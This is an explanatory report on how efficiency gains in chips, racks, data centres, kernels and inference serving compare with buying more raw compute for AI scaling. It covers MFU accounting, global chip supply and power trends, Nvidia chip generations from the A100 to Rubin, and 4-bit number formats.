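# Efficiency gains in chips, racks, data centres, kernels and inference as substitutes for more raw compute in AI scaling

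## What counts as compute, and what does an efficiency gain change?

Compute is the arithmetic that chips do to build and run artificial intelligence models. For more than a decade, developers have improved their models largely by using more compute, which is called scaling. They can get more by adding chips and the electricity to run them. They can also get more useful work from the same number of chips and the same power, through better chip designs, faster links between chips, leaner data centres and better software. Chips, money and grid connections are all scarce, so it matters a good deal how far efficiency gains can substitute for more chips and electricity.

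Demand for compute is large because scaling has diminishing returns. Developers track a language model's training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. As training compute C grows, loss falls towards a floor, and the excess above the floor is roughly proportional to C^(−κ), where κ is a small positive number. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, illustrates the law with κ = 0.063, at which cutting the excess by a tenth takes about 5.3 times as much compute. The Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022, implies a κ of about 0.15, at which the same cut takes about twice as much compute. A better chip or a faster program does not change this curve, but it lowers the number of chips, dollars or joules needed to reach a given point on it.

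### The basic terms

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, by running text through the model and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both handle text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. The work is mostly multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP; FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip can do them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Inference takes about 2, because it has no backward pass to work out corrections.

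Accelerators are chips for this kind of arithmetic, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. An accelerator's speed depends on the precision of the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. Fewer bits allow more operations per second, at some risk to accuracy. Nvidia's nominally 4-bit format, NVFP4, takes about 4.5 bits per number because it adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 16 values.

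Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, and in inference it often matters more than FLOP/s. A model with 20 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 40 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read all 40 gigabytes, which takes 5 milliseconds if its memory delivers 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for that token takes only 0.04 milliseconds at 10^15 FLOP/s, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each read for all of them, but the imbalance is large enough that *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares inference chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s.

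A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example, Beam, which has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion, under 5%, are active for any one token. The arithmetic per token scales with the number of active parameters, but all 501.3 billion must be in memory.

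### The accounting identity

With these terms, a simple product gives the amount of work in a training run:

**useful FLOP = chips × rated FLOP/s × time × MFU**

The last factor, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of the chips' rated speed used for operations the model requires. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) traces the usual calculation to Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model. An engineer measures how many tokens the system processes per second, multiplies by the FLOP each token needs in theory, and divides by the rated peak. For Beam, a chip running at its full rating of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s could train on about 16,000 tokens a second, but at 18% MFU it trains on about 2,900. Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. This repeat work keeps the chip busy but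 does not raise MFU, because the calculation counts only the operations that the model's design requires.

A second line brings in better methods:

**effective compute = useful FLOP × algorithmic multiplier**

Epoch AI defines effective compute as the physical FLOP that a given level of performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. If a new training recipe reaches last year's result with half the operations, its multiplier relative to last year is 2.

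Suppose 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, run for 90 days at 40% MFU. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the run delivers 10^4 × 10^15 × 7.78 × 10^6 × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10^25 useful FLOP. If engineers raise MFU to 50%, the total becomes 3.9 × 10^25. Reaching that total in the same time at 40% MFU would take 12,500 chips, so the improvement is equivalent to adding 2,500 chips. A recipe with a multiplier of 1.25 would also raise effective compute by 25%, but it would not change the useful FLOP.

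The identity assumes that the chips work throughout the run, which they don't in practice. Reflection AI therefore also reports goodput, the share of a training run's elapsed time spent on steps that survive in the final model. Crashes, restarts and lost progress reduce it. Beam's main training run used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, with an average MFU of 18% and goodput of 77%. Multiplying these four figures by the peak throughput of each GPU gives about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

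*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* for the EU AI Act, discusses two methods of estimating training compute, which can be checked against each other. One starts with the hardware, as above. The other starts with the size of the model and its data. For Beam, this gives 6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two results differ by about 8%, which is close for inputs this rounded. Beam's training used 18% of 77%, or roughly a seventh, of what the chips could theoretically have done. Developers can't recover all the rest, because chips have to wait for data and for one another, but they clearly have room to improve efficiency as well as buy more hardware.

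Five layers of the system affect different terms of the identity.

| Layer | Term it changes | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Rated FLOP/s | Each chip does more operations per second |
| Racks | MFU | Faster links cut the time that chips spend waiting for one another |
| Data centres | Number of chips; productive time | Less power for cooling leaves room for more chips, and quick repairs keep them running |
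| Kernels and training software | MFU | Better programs keep the arithmetic units supplied with data |
| Serving | MFU; operations per answer | Shared reads from memory raise utilisation, and stored results avoid repeat work |

A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. The identity fits serving least well. If a server stores its results for a long document and reuses them when the user asks another question, it does fewer FLOP and gives the same answer, so counting FLOP would make the gain look like a loss. Tokens delivered at a speed users accept are a better unit for inference. The choice of unit also affects measurements of the world's supply. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference, where models work through long tasks, grew much faster than 8-bit compute, which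 grew 2.6×.

### Gains per chip, per dollar and per watt

"Twice as efficient" means little without a measure, such as work per chip, per dollar or per watt. If a new chip does twice the FLOP/s of the old one, costs 1.6 times as much and draws 1.5 times the power, it doubles work per chip but raises work per dollar by only 25% and work per watt by 33%. The doubling matters to a company that can't get enough chips, while the 33% matters to one limited by its grid connection.

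The same divergence appears when the hardware doesn't change. Better cooling doesn't make a chip faster, but it can let a data centre power more chips by lowering its power usage effectiveness. This is the ratio of the data centre's total power to the power that reaches the computing equipment. If it falls from 1.4 to 1.12, the same connection can feed 25% more chips. The 10,000-chip developer above could then power 2,500 more. The rise in MFU was equivalent to adding the same number, but here the developer has to buy them.

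A rise in MFU requires no new chips but may increase power use, because busier arithmetic units draw more. If each chip went from 900 to 1,000 watts as MFU rose from 40% to 50%, work per chip would grow by 25% and work per watt by 12.5%. How closely power follows MFU depends on what limits the work, and low MFU does not guarantee low power use. When memory is the bottleneck, a GPU can look fully occupied while its MFU drops, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026).

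Work per dollar also depends on how long the owner keeps the chip. In a forecasting model, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's FLOP/s by its useful life and divides by its price. The model assumes that owners keep chips longer when progress is slower, for three years if new chips improve by 30% a year and for twelve if improvement stops. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s could do at most 9.5 × 10^22 operations in three years and four times that in twelve, so its lifetime FLOP per purchase dollar would quadruple without any change to the chip. The calculation leaves out electricity, but it shows why a figure for FLOP per dollar needs to be given with its depreciation period.

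### Logical compute and physical burden

Lu proposes a cleaner separation. The C in a scaling law, he argues, is best read as *logical compute*: the work implied by a dense model running at one uniform precision, whatever shortcuts the engineers take in practice. Against it he sets the physical burden of getting that work done, in time, power and hardware. Energy is the part he writes down:

**energy = logical compute ÷ logical efficiency**

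Logical efficiency thus has units of FLOP per joule. If the chips in the 90-day example draw 1,000 watts each, they deliver 4 × 10^11 logical FLOP per joule at 40% MFU, and the run uses 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Doubling the efficiency halves the energy without changing the model's expected loss. MFU measures the same work relative to the vendor's rated peak. Lu distrusts that peak as a baseline because it changes with number formats and reporting conventions.

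He then splits the efficiency into four factors:

**logical efficiency ≈ silicon × numerical × architectural × systems**

The silicon factor covers the energy that the devices and their memory use. The numerical factor covers gains from lower precision, and the architectural factor covers gains from designs that skip work, such as routing tokens to a few experts. The systems factor covers kernels, scheduling, communication and utilisation. Lu calls the split "only heuristic" because the terms interact strongly. For instance, a 4-bit format speeds up arithmetic very little on a chip without fast 4-bit units, so the numerical gain depends on the silicon. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model does less arithmetic per token but sends more traffic between chips, which can cancel part of the architectural gain.

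In principle, there is good reason to hold logical compute fixed when measuring efficiency. If every saving from sparsity or low precision also changed the definition of compute, nobody could tell whether a system had become more efficient or its owner had only changed the unit.

Engineers can calculate Lu's logical compute for dense models but can only estimate it for sparse ones, which many developers now build, because the dense reference is hard to determine. Lu identifies logical compute with the numerator of MFU, yet engineers who measure an MoE model count only its active parameters, as Reflection AI does. The dense model that would match Beam's performance presumably has more than 23.4 billion parameters, but nobody has trained it to check.

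### Counting one gain twice

The easiest mistake with low-precision runs is to multiply MFU by the wrong peak, because papers define its denominator differently. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always divides by the chip's 16-bit peak, while *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* divides by the peak for the format in use. If a chip has a 16-bit peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) and an 8-bit peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s, and switching a training run from 16 to 8 bits raises throughput from 400 to 600 TFLOP/s, a gain of 1.5×, then MFU rises from 40% to 60% under the first definition but falls from 40% to 30% under the second. Both percentages are correct, and each gives 600 TFLOP/s when multiplied by the peak used to calculate it. An analyst who multiplies the 60% in the engineers' report by the 8-bit peak on the vendor's data sheet gets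 1,200 TFLOP/s, twice the actual throughput.

The same double counting happens in inference when someone credits a new chip with its 4-bit rating and then multiplies by the gain from quantisation, which converts a finished model to fewer bits. Much of that gain comes from running the chip at its 4-bit rate, which the rating already includes. Comparing chips in one number format and entering the change of format once, under Lu's numerical factor, avoids this.

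Another mistake is to multiply gains from different workloads. Reflection AI compared tokens per GPU for the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Beam. With requests of a fixed length, the 4-bit version's gain was 6.0× when each user received 50 tokens a second, and 4.2× at 100. On recorded coding sessions it was at least 3.7×. Those figures compare a four-GPU system with an eight-GPU one; with eight GPUs on both sides, the gains fall to 4.2×, 3.5× and at least 2.4×. Separately, speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, sped up generation by between 1.9× and 3.0×. Multiplying the highest figures gives 18× and multiplying the lowest gives about 4.5×, but Reflection AI did not measure either combined gain. The 3.0× comes from school mathematics problems run one at a time, and the 6.0× from a system with roughly a hundred requests in progress.

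Even on a single workload, the combined gain from several improvements seldom equals the product of their separate gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested improvements to the design and training of small language models, first one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the combined improvements delivered only 7.9×. These experiments concern algorithms, so the shortfall may differ in size for chips and kernels. But the gains from two techniques that remove the same bottleneck will overlap in any layer.

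Growth factors can be multiplied together when they cover separate things. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply growth in compute per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate that effective compute grows about 10× a year. They also note that the falling price of AI services reflects better serving and price competition as well as gains in hardware and algorithms. Multiplying that price decline by the hardware trend would therefore count the hardware gains twice.

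### Where system gains end and algorithmic progress begins

Algorithmic progress means gains from a model's architecture, data and training recipe. Despite the name, data may account for most of the gain, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues. A workable test for a system-level gain, by contrast, is whether the model still gives the same outputs. A faster kernel passes, apart from small rounding differences. So does speculative decoding with the usual checking rule, which preserves the large model's output probabilities exactly. Quantisation nearly passes. The 4-bit Beam scored 0.45 percentage points lower than the original on average across 22 benchmarks, though Reflection AI warns that individual scores vary from run to run. A new architecture fails because it is a different model.

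The distinction matters because an algorithmic multiplier may change with scale, whereas a rise in MFU from 40% to 50% gives 25% more useful compute from the same hardware in the same time, whatever the size of the run that achieves it. Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match the old method's result at C. When they compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one. The multiplier also depends on the baseline, so it is incomplete without a reference method and a scale.

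Some techniques involve both algorithmic changes and hardware or serving efficiency. Mixture of experts is an architectural choice, and Gundlach and colleagues count it as algorithmic, with a gain of about 2× taken from the literature. How much of that gain a developer keeps depends on the hardware, since tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold their experts. During Beam's main training run, Reflection AI kept that traffic inside single racks, where the links are fastest. Compressed attention is also an architectural change, but most of its benefit comes in serving. A language model normally stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. With compressed attention, the model is trained to store a smaller record, so the same memory can hold longer conversations or serve more users. An analyst can reasonably count this as an algorithmic gain,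 if the serving gain is measured against a model that already has compressed attention, or as a serving gain, if the algorithmic multiplier leaves it out.

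## How fast is the physical supply of AI compute growing?

A 25% rise in MFU is equivalent to having 25% more chips, but its importance depends on how quickly developers are getting more chips anyway. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5× a year. At that rate, a one-off gain of 25% equals about three months of growth.

### Counting the chips

No chipmaker publishes a full record of what it sells, so Epoch AI mostly estimates chip sales from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it takes the quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each part by that model's estimated price. At an estimated 2024 price of about $28,000 for an H100, a billion dollars of revenue corresponds to about 35,000 chips.

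Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, both outside China. For comparison, the revenue model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips.

Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI calculates how many by taking Broadcom's revenue from Google, which it estimates at about $12 billion in 2025, and dividing it by a chip price calculated from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside estimates, which differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, possibly for a narrower category.

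Chip counts estimated from indirect evidence can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated from data on Amazon's data centres that the company had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed about 1.4 million. Each chip has roughly two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, so the overestimate was about 740,000 H100-equivalents. That is a large error for one company but only about 5% of the world total of just over 15 million in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026. In most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

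An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit makes different chips easy to add up, but it leaves out memory, the links between chips and how much of the rated speed users achieve. Nvidia's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but still counts as one H100-equivalent.

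The totals also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Retirements matter less, because recent sales make up most of the total.

### Total capacity and new capacity

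In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Additions grew roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in bulk.

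Total capacity is a stock, and each quarter's sales add to it. If sales grow at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. If sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows more gradually. The invented figures below start from zero capacity and use growth rates similar to the real ones until sales level off in the fifth year.

| Year | Capacity added | Growth in additions | Total at year's end | Growth in total |
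|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 37.5 | 1× | 97 | 1.6× |

In years 3 and 4 the stock grows faster than sales, because the earlier surge left sales high relative to the stock. In year 5 sales don't grow at all, yet the stock still rises by more than 60%. Epoch AI's figures for actual growth in 2025 fit this pattern, with the stock tripling while new capacity grew 2.7×.

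Epoch AI's 3.3× trend and the 2.5× estimate are both fitted to quarterly sales, so they differ largely because only the 3.3× trend includes the surge of 2023. Wider coverage may also have raised the longer trend a little, because the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. In the January version, these companies supplied about 25% of the capacity added in the first quarter of 2024. The 2.5× estimate is therefore the better baseline for comparing efficiency gains with current growth in supply.

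Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant. It could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

### Memory bandwidth

Epoch AI separately estimates total memory bandwidth, which often limits inference, by multiplying the number of each chip shipped by that chip's bandwidth. The hardest part is splitting Nvidia's Hopper sales between the H100 and the H200, because the company reports them together. The estimated total for chips shipped since 2022 is about 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1× a year. Other reasonable assumptions about which variants sold give totals of 68 to 75 million and growth of 4.0× to 4.5× a year.

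Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that compute grew 3.4× a year over the same period, so bandwidth per unit of compute rose by about 20% a year. Suppose a server can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, but the reading takes twice as long. Memory then limits its speed. If bandwidth keeps gaining 20% a year on compute, the two times become equal in a little under four years. After that, arithmetic is the limit, and capacity grows only as fast as compute. When Epoch AI modelled a fixed language model running on the world's Blackwell chips, capacity grew about 3.4× a year for both short and long requests.

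### What limits production

To make an AI chip, manufacturers place a processor, or logic die, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connect them on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity holds up the finished chip. In 2025 the bottlenecks were packaging and HBM rather than logic dies, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

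The memory constraint looks harder to relieve. Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90% of all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) produced in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026. If AI chipmakers had bought all the rest, they would have had at most about 11% more memory. Larger gains have to come from new production, or from chips and models that need less memory for the same work.

Memory's share of what the main American designers spent on chip components also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, Epoch AI estimates. Newer chips carry more memory, so the rising share doesn't prove a shortage. Using less memory per user, for example with a smaller KV cache, still saves on the most expensive part of the chip.

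### Power and the largest sites

Chips also need buildings and electricity. The chips in the January 2026 data would draw over 10 gigawatts at their rated maximum. Servers, networks and cooling bring a data centre's total draw to roughly twice that of its chips, which implies more than 20 gigawatts if all the chips were running.

Epoch AI calculates from satellite images and permits that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, reached 300,000 in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026. Projections from June 2026 had Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, reaching 1.1 million in July, and by November Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed it as the world's largest.

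The same projections imply that growth will slow. They show no new record until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site should reach 2 million, followed by Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. Going from 1.1 to 3.7 million in 18 months means doubling about every ten months, whereas the earlier pace would lead to about 6.5 million. But the list may miss sites started later, since developers now turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years.

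The power capacity of the largest site has grown more slowly than the record for compute at a single site. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's power capacity for computing equipment has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3× a year, compared with 3.3× for compute, so compute per watt at the record sites rose about 1.4× a year. The comparison is rough, because one site can hold the power record while another holds the compute record. If it is about right for the whole industry, then for the amount of compute added each year to grow 2.5×, the amount of power added must grow about 1.8×. Without the improvement in chips and sites, the amount of power added would also have to grow 2.5×.

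### What has driven growth in training compute

The supply figures cover all AI chips, whatever their owners use them for. Epoch AI studied the compute used to train leading models by fitting separate growth trends to chip speed, the number of chips and the length of the training run for the largest models since 2018.

These three factors multiply, so their contributions are calculated from logarithms rather than by adding percentage increases. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth multiple divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

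| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 0.43 | 33% |
| Together | 3.65× | 1.29 | 100% |

More chips contributed the largest share of the growth in training compute, and better chips contributed about a quarter. Longer training runs contributed a third without adding to the world's stock of chips, but they can't keep lengthening at this pace. If run length started at 90 days and grew 1.53× a year, runs would last almost 11 months after three years, and newer chips and methods might overtake a run that long before it finished.

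The product of the three trends, 3.65× a year, is lower than the 4.17× that Epoch AI finds when it fits a trend directly to training compute. The estimates differ because developers may disclose how many chips they used but not how long they ran them, so each of the three trends comes from a different set of models. When Epoch AI took only the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and fitted a trend to the results, it found growth of 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

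The shortfall disappears among models with complete data, so rising MFU isn't needed to explain it, even though MFU grew about 1.1× a year and 3.65 × 1.1 is about 4.0. The MFU trend rests on only 22 models, with a 90% interval of 1.0× to 1.2×, and Epoch AI left it out of the main breakdown. If included, MFU would have accounted for about 7% of growth. Better use of chips has therefore added far less to training compute than buying more of them. Its potential is also limited, since raising MFU from 40% to the maximum of 100% would be a one-time 2.5× gain in useful work.

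Hardware performance has grown at a similar rate in large computing clusters and in training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5× a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6×. In the data on training runs, multiplying the growth in chip speed by the growth in chip numbers gives 2.4× a year. Better chips supplied half the growth in clusters and about 40% of the hardware growth in training runs. The choice of years explains part of the difference, since chip speed in the data on training runs grows 1.6× a year if the trend starts in 2017.

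### Better chips are already in the total

Growth in raw FLOP therefore includes the gains from better chips. Multiplying 4.17× growth in training compute by 1.41 for faster chips gives 5.9×, which counts the chips' improvement twice. Repeating the mistake for five years makes the forecast too high by a factor of 5.6.

Sales data carry the same risk of double counting. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, while their combined computing power doubled. A shift to more powerful TPUs accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.2×. Growth in H100-equivalents already includes this factor, so multiplying by it is only correct when starting from growth in the number of chips.

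Sales figures already include any extra chips that an owner buys to use power saved on cooling. They record only the chips' rated speed, though, so an analyst can multiply them by a gain in MFU. Training compute counts the operations that a run completed, so its 4.17× figure already includes any gain in MFU.

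## How do better chips give more operations per dollar and per watt?

Faster chips have supplied about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018. Their speed comes from several kinds of engineering, some of which have much more room left to improve than others. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2023) separated the main kinds for the company's chips. Nvidia's K20X did 3.94 trillion operations a second in 2012, and its H100 did 4,000 trillion a decade later, about a thousand times as many.

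| Source of gain | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | From 32 bits per number to 8 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | One instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | Four generations of manufacturing |
| Sparsity | 2× | The chip skips some multiplications by zero |

Any such split is partly a convention, because designers built the new arithmetic units from the extra transistors that shrinking provided. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes growth of 36% a year in 16-bit speed to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and specialised design. The two accounts roughly agree on the size of the gains. Dally's come to 31× without number formats and sparsity, and growth of 36% a year comes to 22× over ten years.

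In November 2024 Dally raised the total to 5,000× since 2012, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). The higher figure reflects the newer Blackwell chip, which performs 20,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. He put the gain in the hardware's energy efficiency at 1,250×, which implies that a single chip draws about four times as much power as in 2012.

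### Transistors and dies

A transistor uses energy when it switches, because switching charges or drains a tiny capacitance. The energy is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, and more of them fit in a given area. Voltage used to fall along with transistor size, so each generation of chips could switch more transistors at higher speed on the same power. Voltage largely stopped falling this way in the mid-2000s. Single-threaded processors sped up by 52% a year in the 1980s but by only 3% a year by 2018, according to a lecture by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson recounted in Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*.

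Designers can also make the chip bigger. A lithography machine can expose only about 8 square centimetres at once, so a larger chip has to combine more than one die. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors on two dies, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes a second, according to Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*. Its successor, Rubin, also uses two dies but has 336 billion transistors.

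Adding a second die to a chip increases the work it can do, but does little for work per dollar or per watt, because the second die needs about as much silicon and power as the first. At 16 bits, the two-die B200 is rated at 2.3 times the speed of the single-die H100, so each of its dies is only about 14% faster than the H100's.

### Matrix units and sparsity

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on an older manufacturing process. If the instruction does one 16-bit multiplication and addition, the arithmetic uses 1.5 picojoules, a twentieth of the overhead.

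Nvidia addressed this with the tensor core, a unit introduced with the V100 in 2017 that multiplies small matrices in one instruction. The arithmetic in its 16-bit matrix instruction takes 110 picojoules, so the same 30 picojoules of overhead adds about a quarter. By 2024 the overhead was below 10%, according to the National Academies' account of Dally's talk. Making instructions larger still could therefore save less than a tenth of the energy.

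Structured sparsity saves work by skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's tensor cores, since the A100, can double their rate when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Developers create that pattern by setting some weights to zero and retraining the model to recover its accuracy. Nvidia's sparse ratings count the skipped multiplications. For an ordinary, dense model, the H100's 4,000 trillion operations a second drop to 2,000 trillion, and Dally's thousandfold gain drops to 500×.

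### Fewer bits and faster memory

A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size and energy grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules, a 16-bit one takes 1.1, and an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2. This fits the 16× gain he credits to cutting 32 bits to 8. Within one chip the gain is usually smaller. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles throughput. One likely reason is that the amount of data sent to the multipliers shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits.

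Fetching a number from memory can use far more energy than multiplying it. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from ordinary external memory uses 640 picojoules, while reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit uses 5. High-bandwidth memory shortens the distance data travels by placing stacks of memory chips beside the processor, with thousands of tiny vertical wires running through each stack. This short, wide connection carries more data per second than a link across a circuit board and uses less energy per bit.

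### From the A100 to Rubin

The table gives dense ratings for four generations of Nvidia chips, in trillions of operations a second.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit | 624 (integers) | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit floating point | – | – | 9,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
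| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 192 | 288 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | about 1,800 |
| Price | $15,000 | $30,000 | about $37,000 | not public |

The A100's price is Epoch AI's figure for the 40-gigabyte version at release, and the H100's is Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. The B200's price is for the GB200, a version of the chip with a rated speed about 10% higher. That price is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that a GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 priced at $26,000.

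At 16 bits, Rubin's rated speed is 12.8 times the A100's. A developer who trained at 16 bits on the A100 and moves to 4 bits on Rubin gets 112 times the rated speed, so the change of format contributes a further 8.75×. Over six years, rated speed grew 2.2× a year with the change of format and 1.5× a year without it.

Rubin's 8.75× speedup from 16 bits to 4 comes partly from using fewer bits, which should bring about 4×, as it does on the B200, and partly from Nvidia shifting the chip's design towards low-precision arithmetic. SemiAnalysis finds that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 8 and 4 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16. Rubin also has 1.6 times as many transistors, so its 16-bit speed per transistor hasn't improved.

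Announcements can make the step from Blackwell to Rubin look larger than it is. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported a fivefold gain in inference speed, from 10 petaflops (10,000 trillion operations a second) to 50. But Rubin's 50 is a sparse figure, as Tom's Hardware points out, while Blackwell's 10 is a dense one. The gain is 3.5× between dense figures and 2.5× between sparse ones, taking the 20 petaflops that Dally quoted as Blackwell's sparse figure.

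Work per watt depends even more on the number format. The A100 does 0.78 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, the H100 1.4, the B200 2.25 and Rubin about 2.2, so the latest generation brings no improvement at 16 bits. At 4 bits, Rubin does about 19 trillion operations per joule and the B200 does 9 trillion. Rubin's power draw is the least certain number here. It comes from AgentWiki, which lists 1,800 watts for an efficient mode and 2,300 for a faster one. Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per chip including networks and cooling, which fits 1,800 watts better than 2,300.

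### How 4-bit numbers keep their accuracy

These gains are real only if models can tolerate the rounding. A 4-bit floating-point number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, explains how to pretrain models with so few values.

Software groups the numbers into blocks and gives each block a scaling factor that maps its largest number to 6. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scaling factor is 0.02. Another number in the block, 0.042, then becomes 2.1, rounds to 2 and is scaled back to 0.040. If the block also contained an outlier of 1.2, the scaling factor would be 0.2, so 0.042 would become 0.21 and round to zero.

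Small blocks limit the damage from an outlier. NVFP4's blocks of 16 are half the size of those in MXFP4, an industry-standard format. MXFP4 also restricts scaling factors to powers of two. In the example, it would round the factor up from 0.02 to about 0.031, so the largest number would become 3.84 and the value 6 would go unused. NVFP4's 8-bit block factors have finer steps, and another factor for the whole array of numbers keeps the block factors in range.

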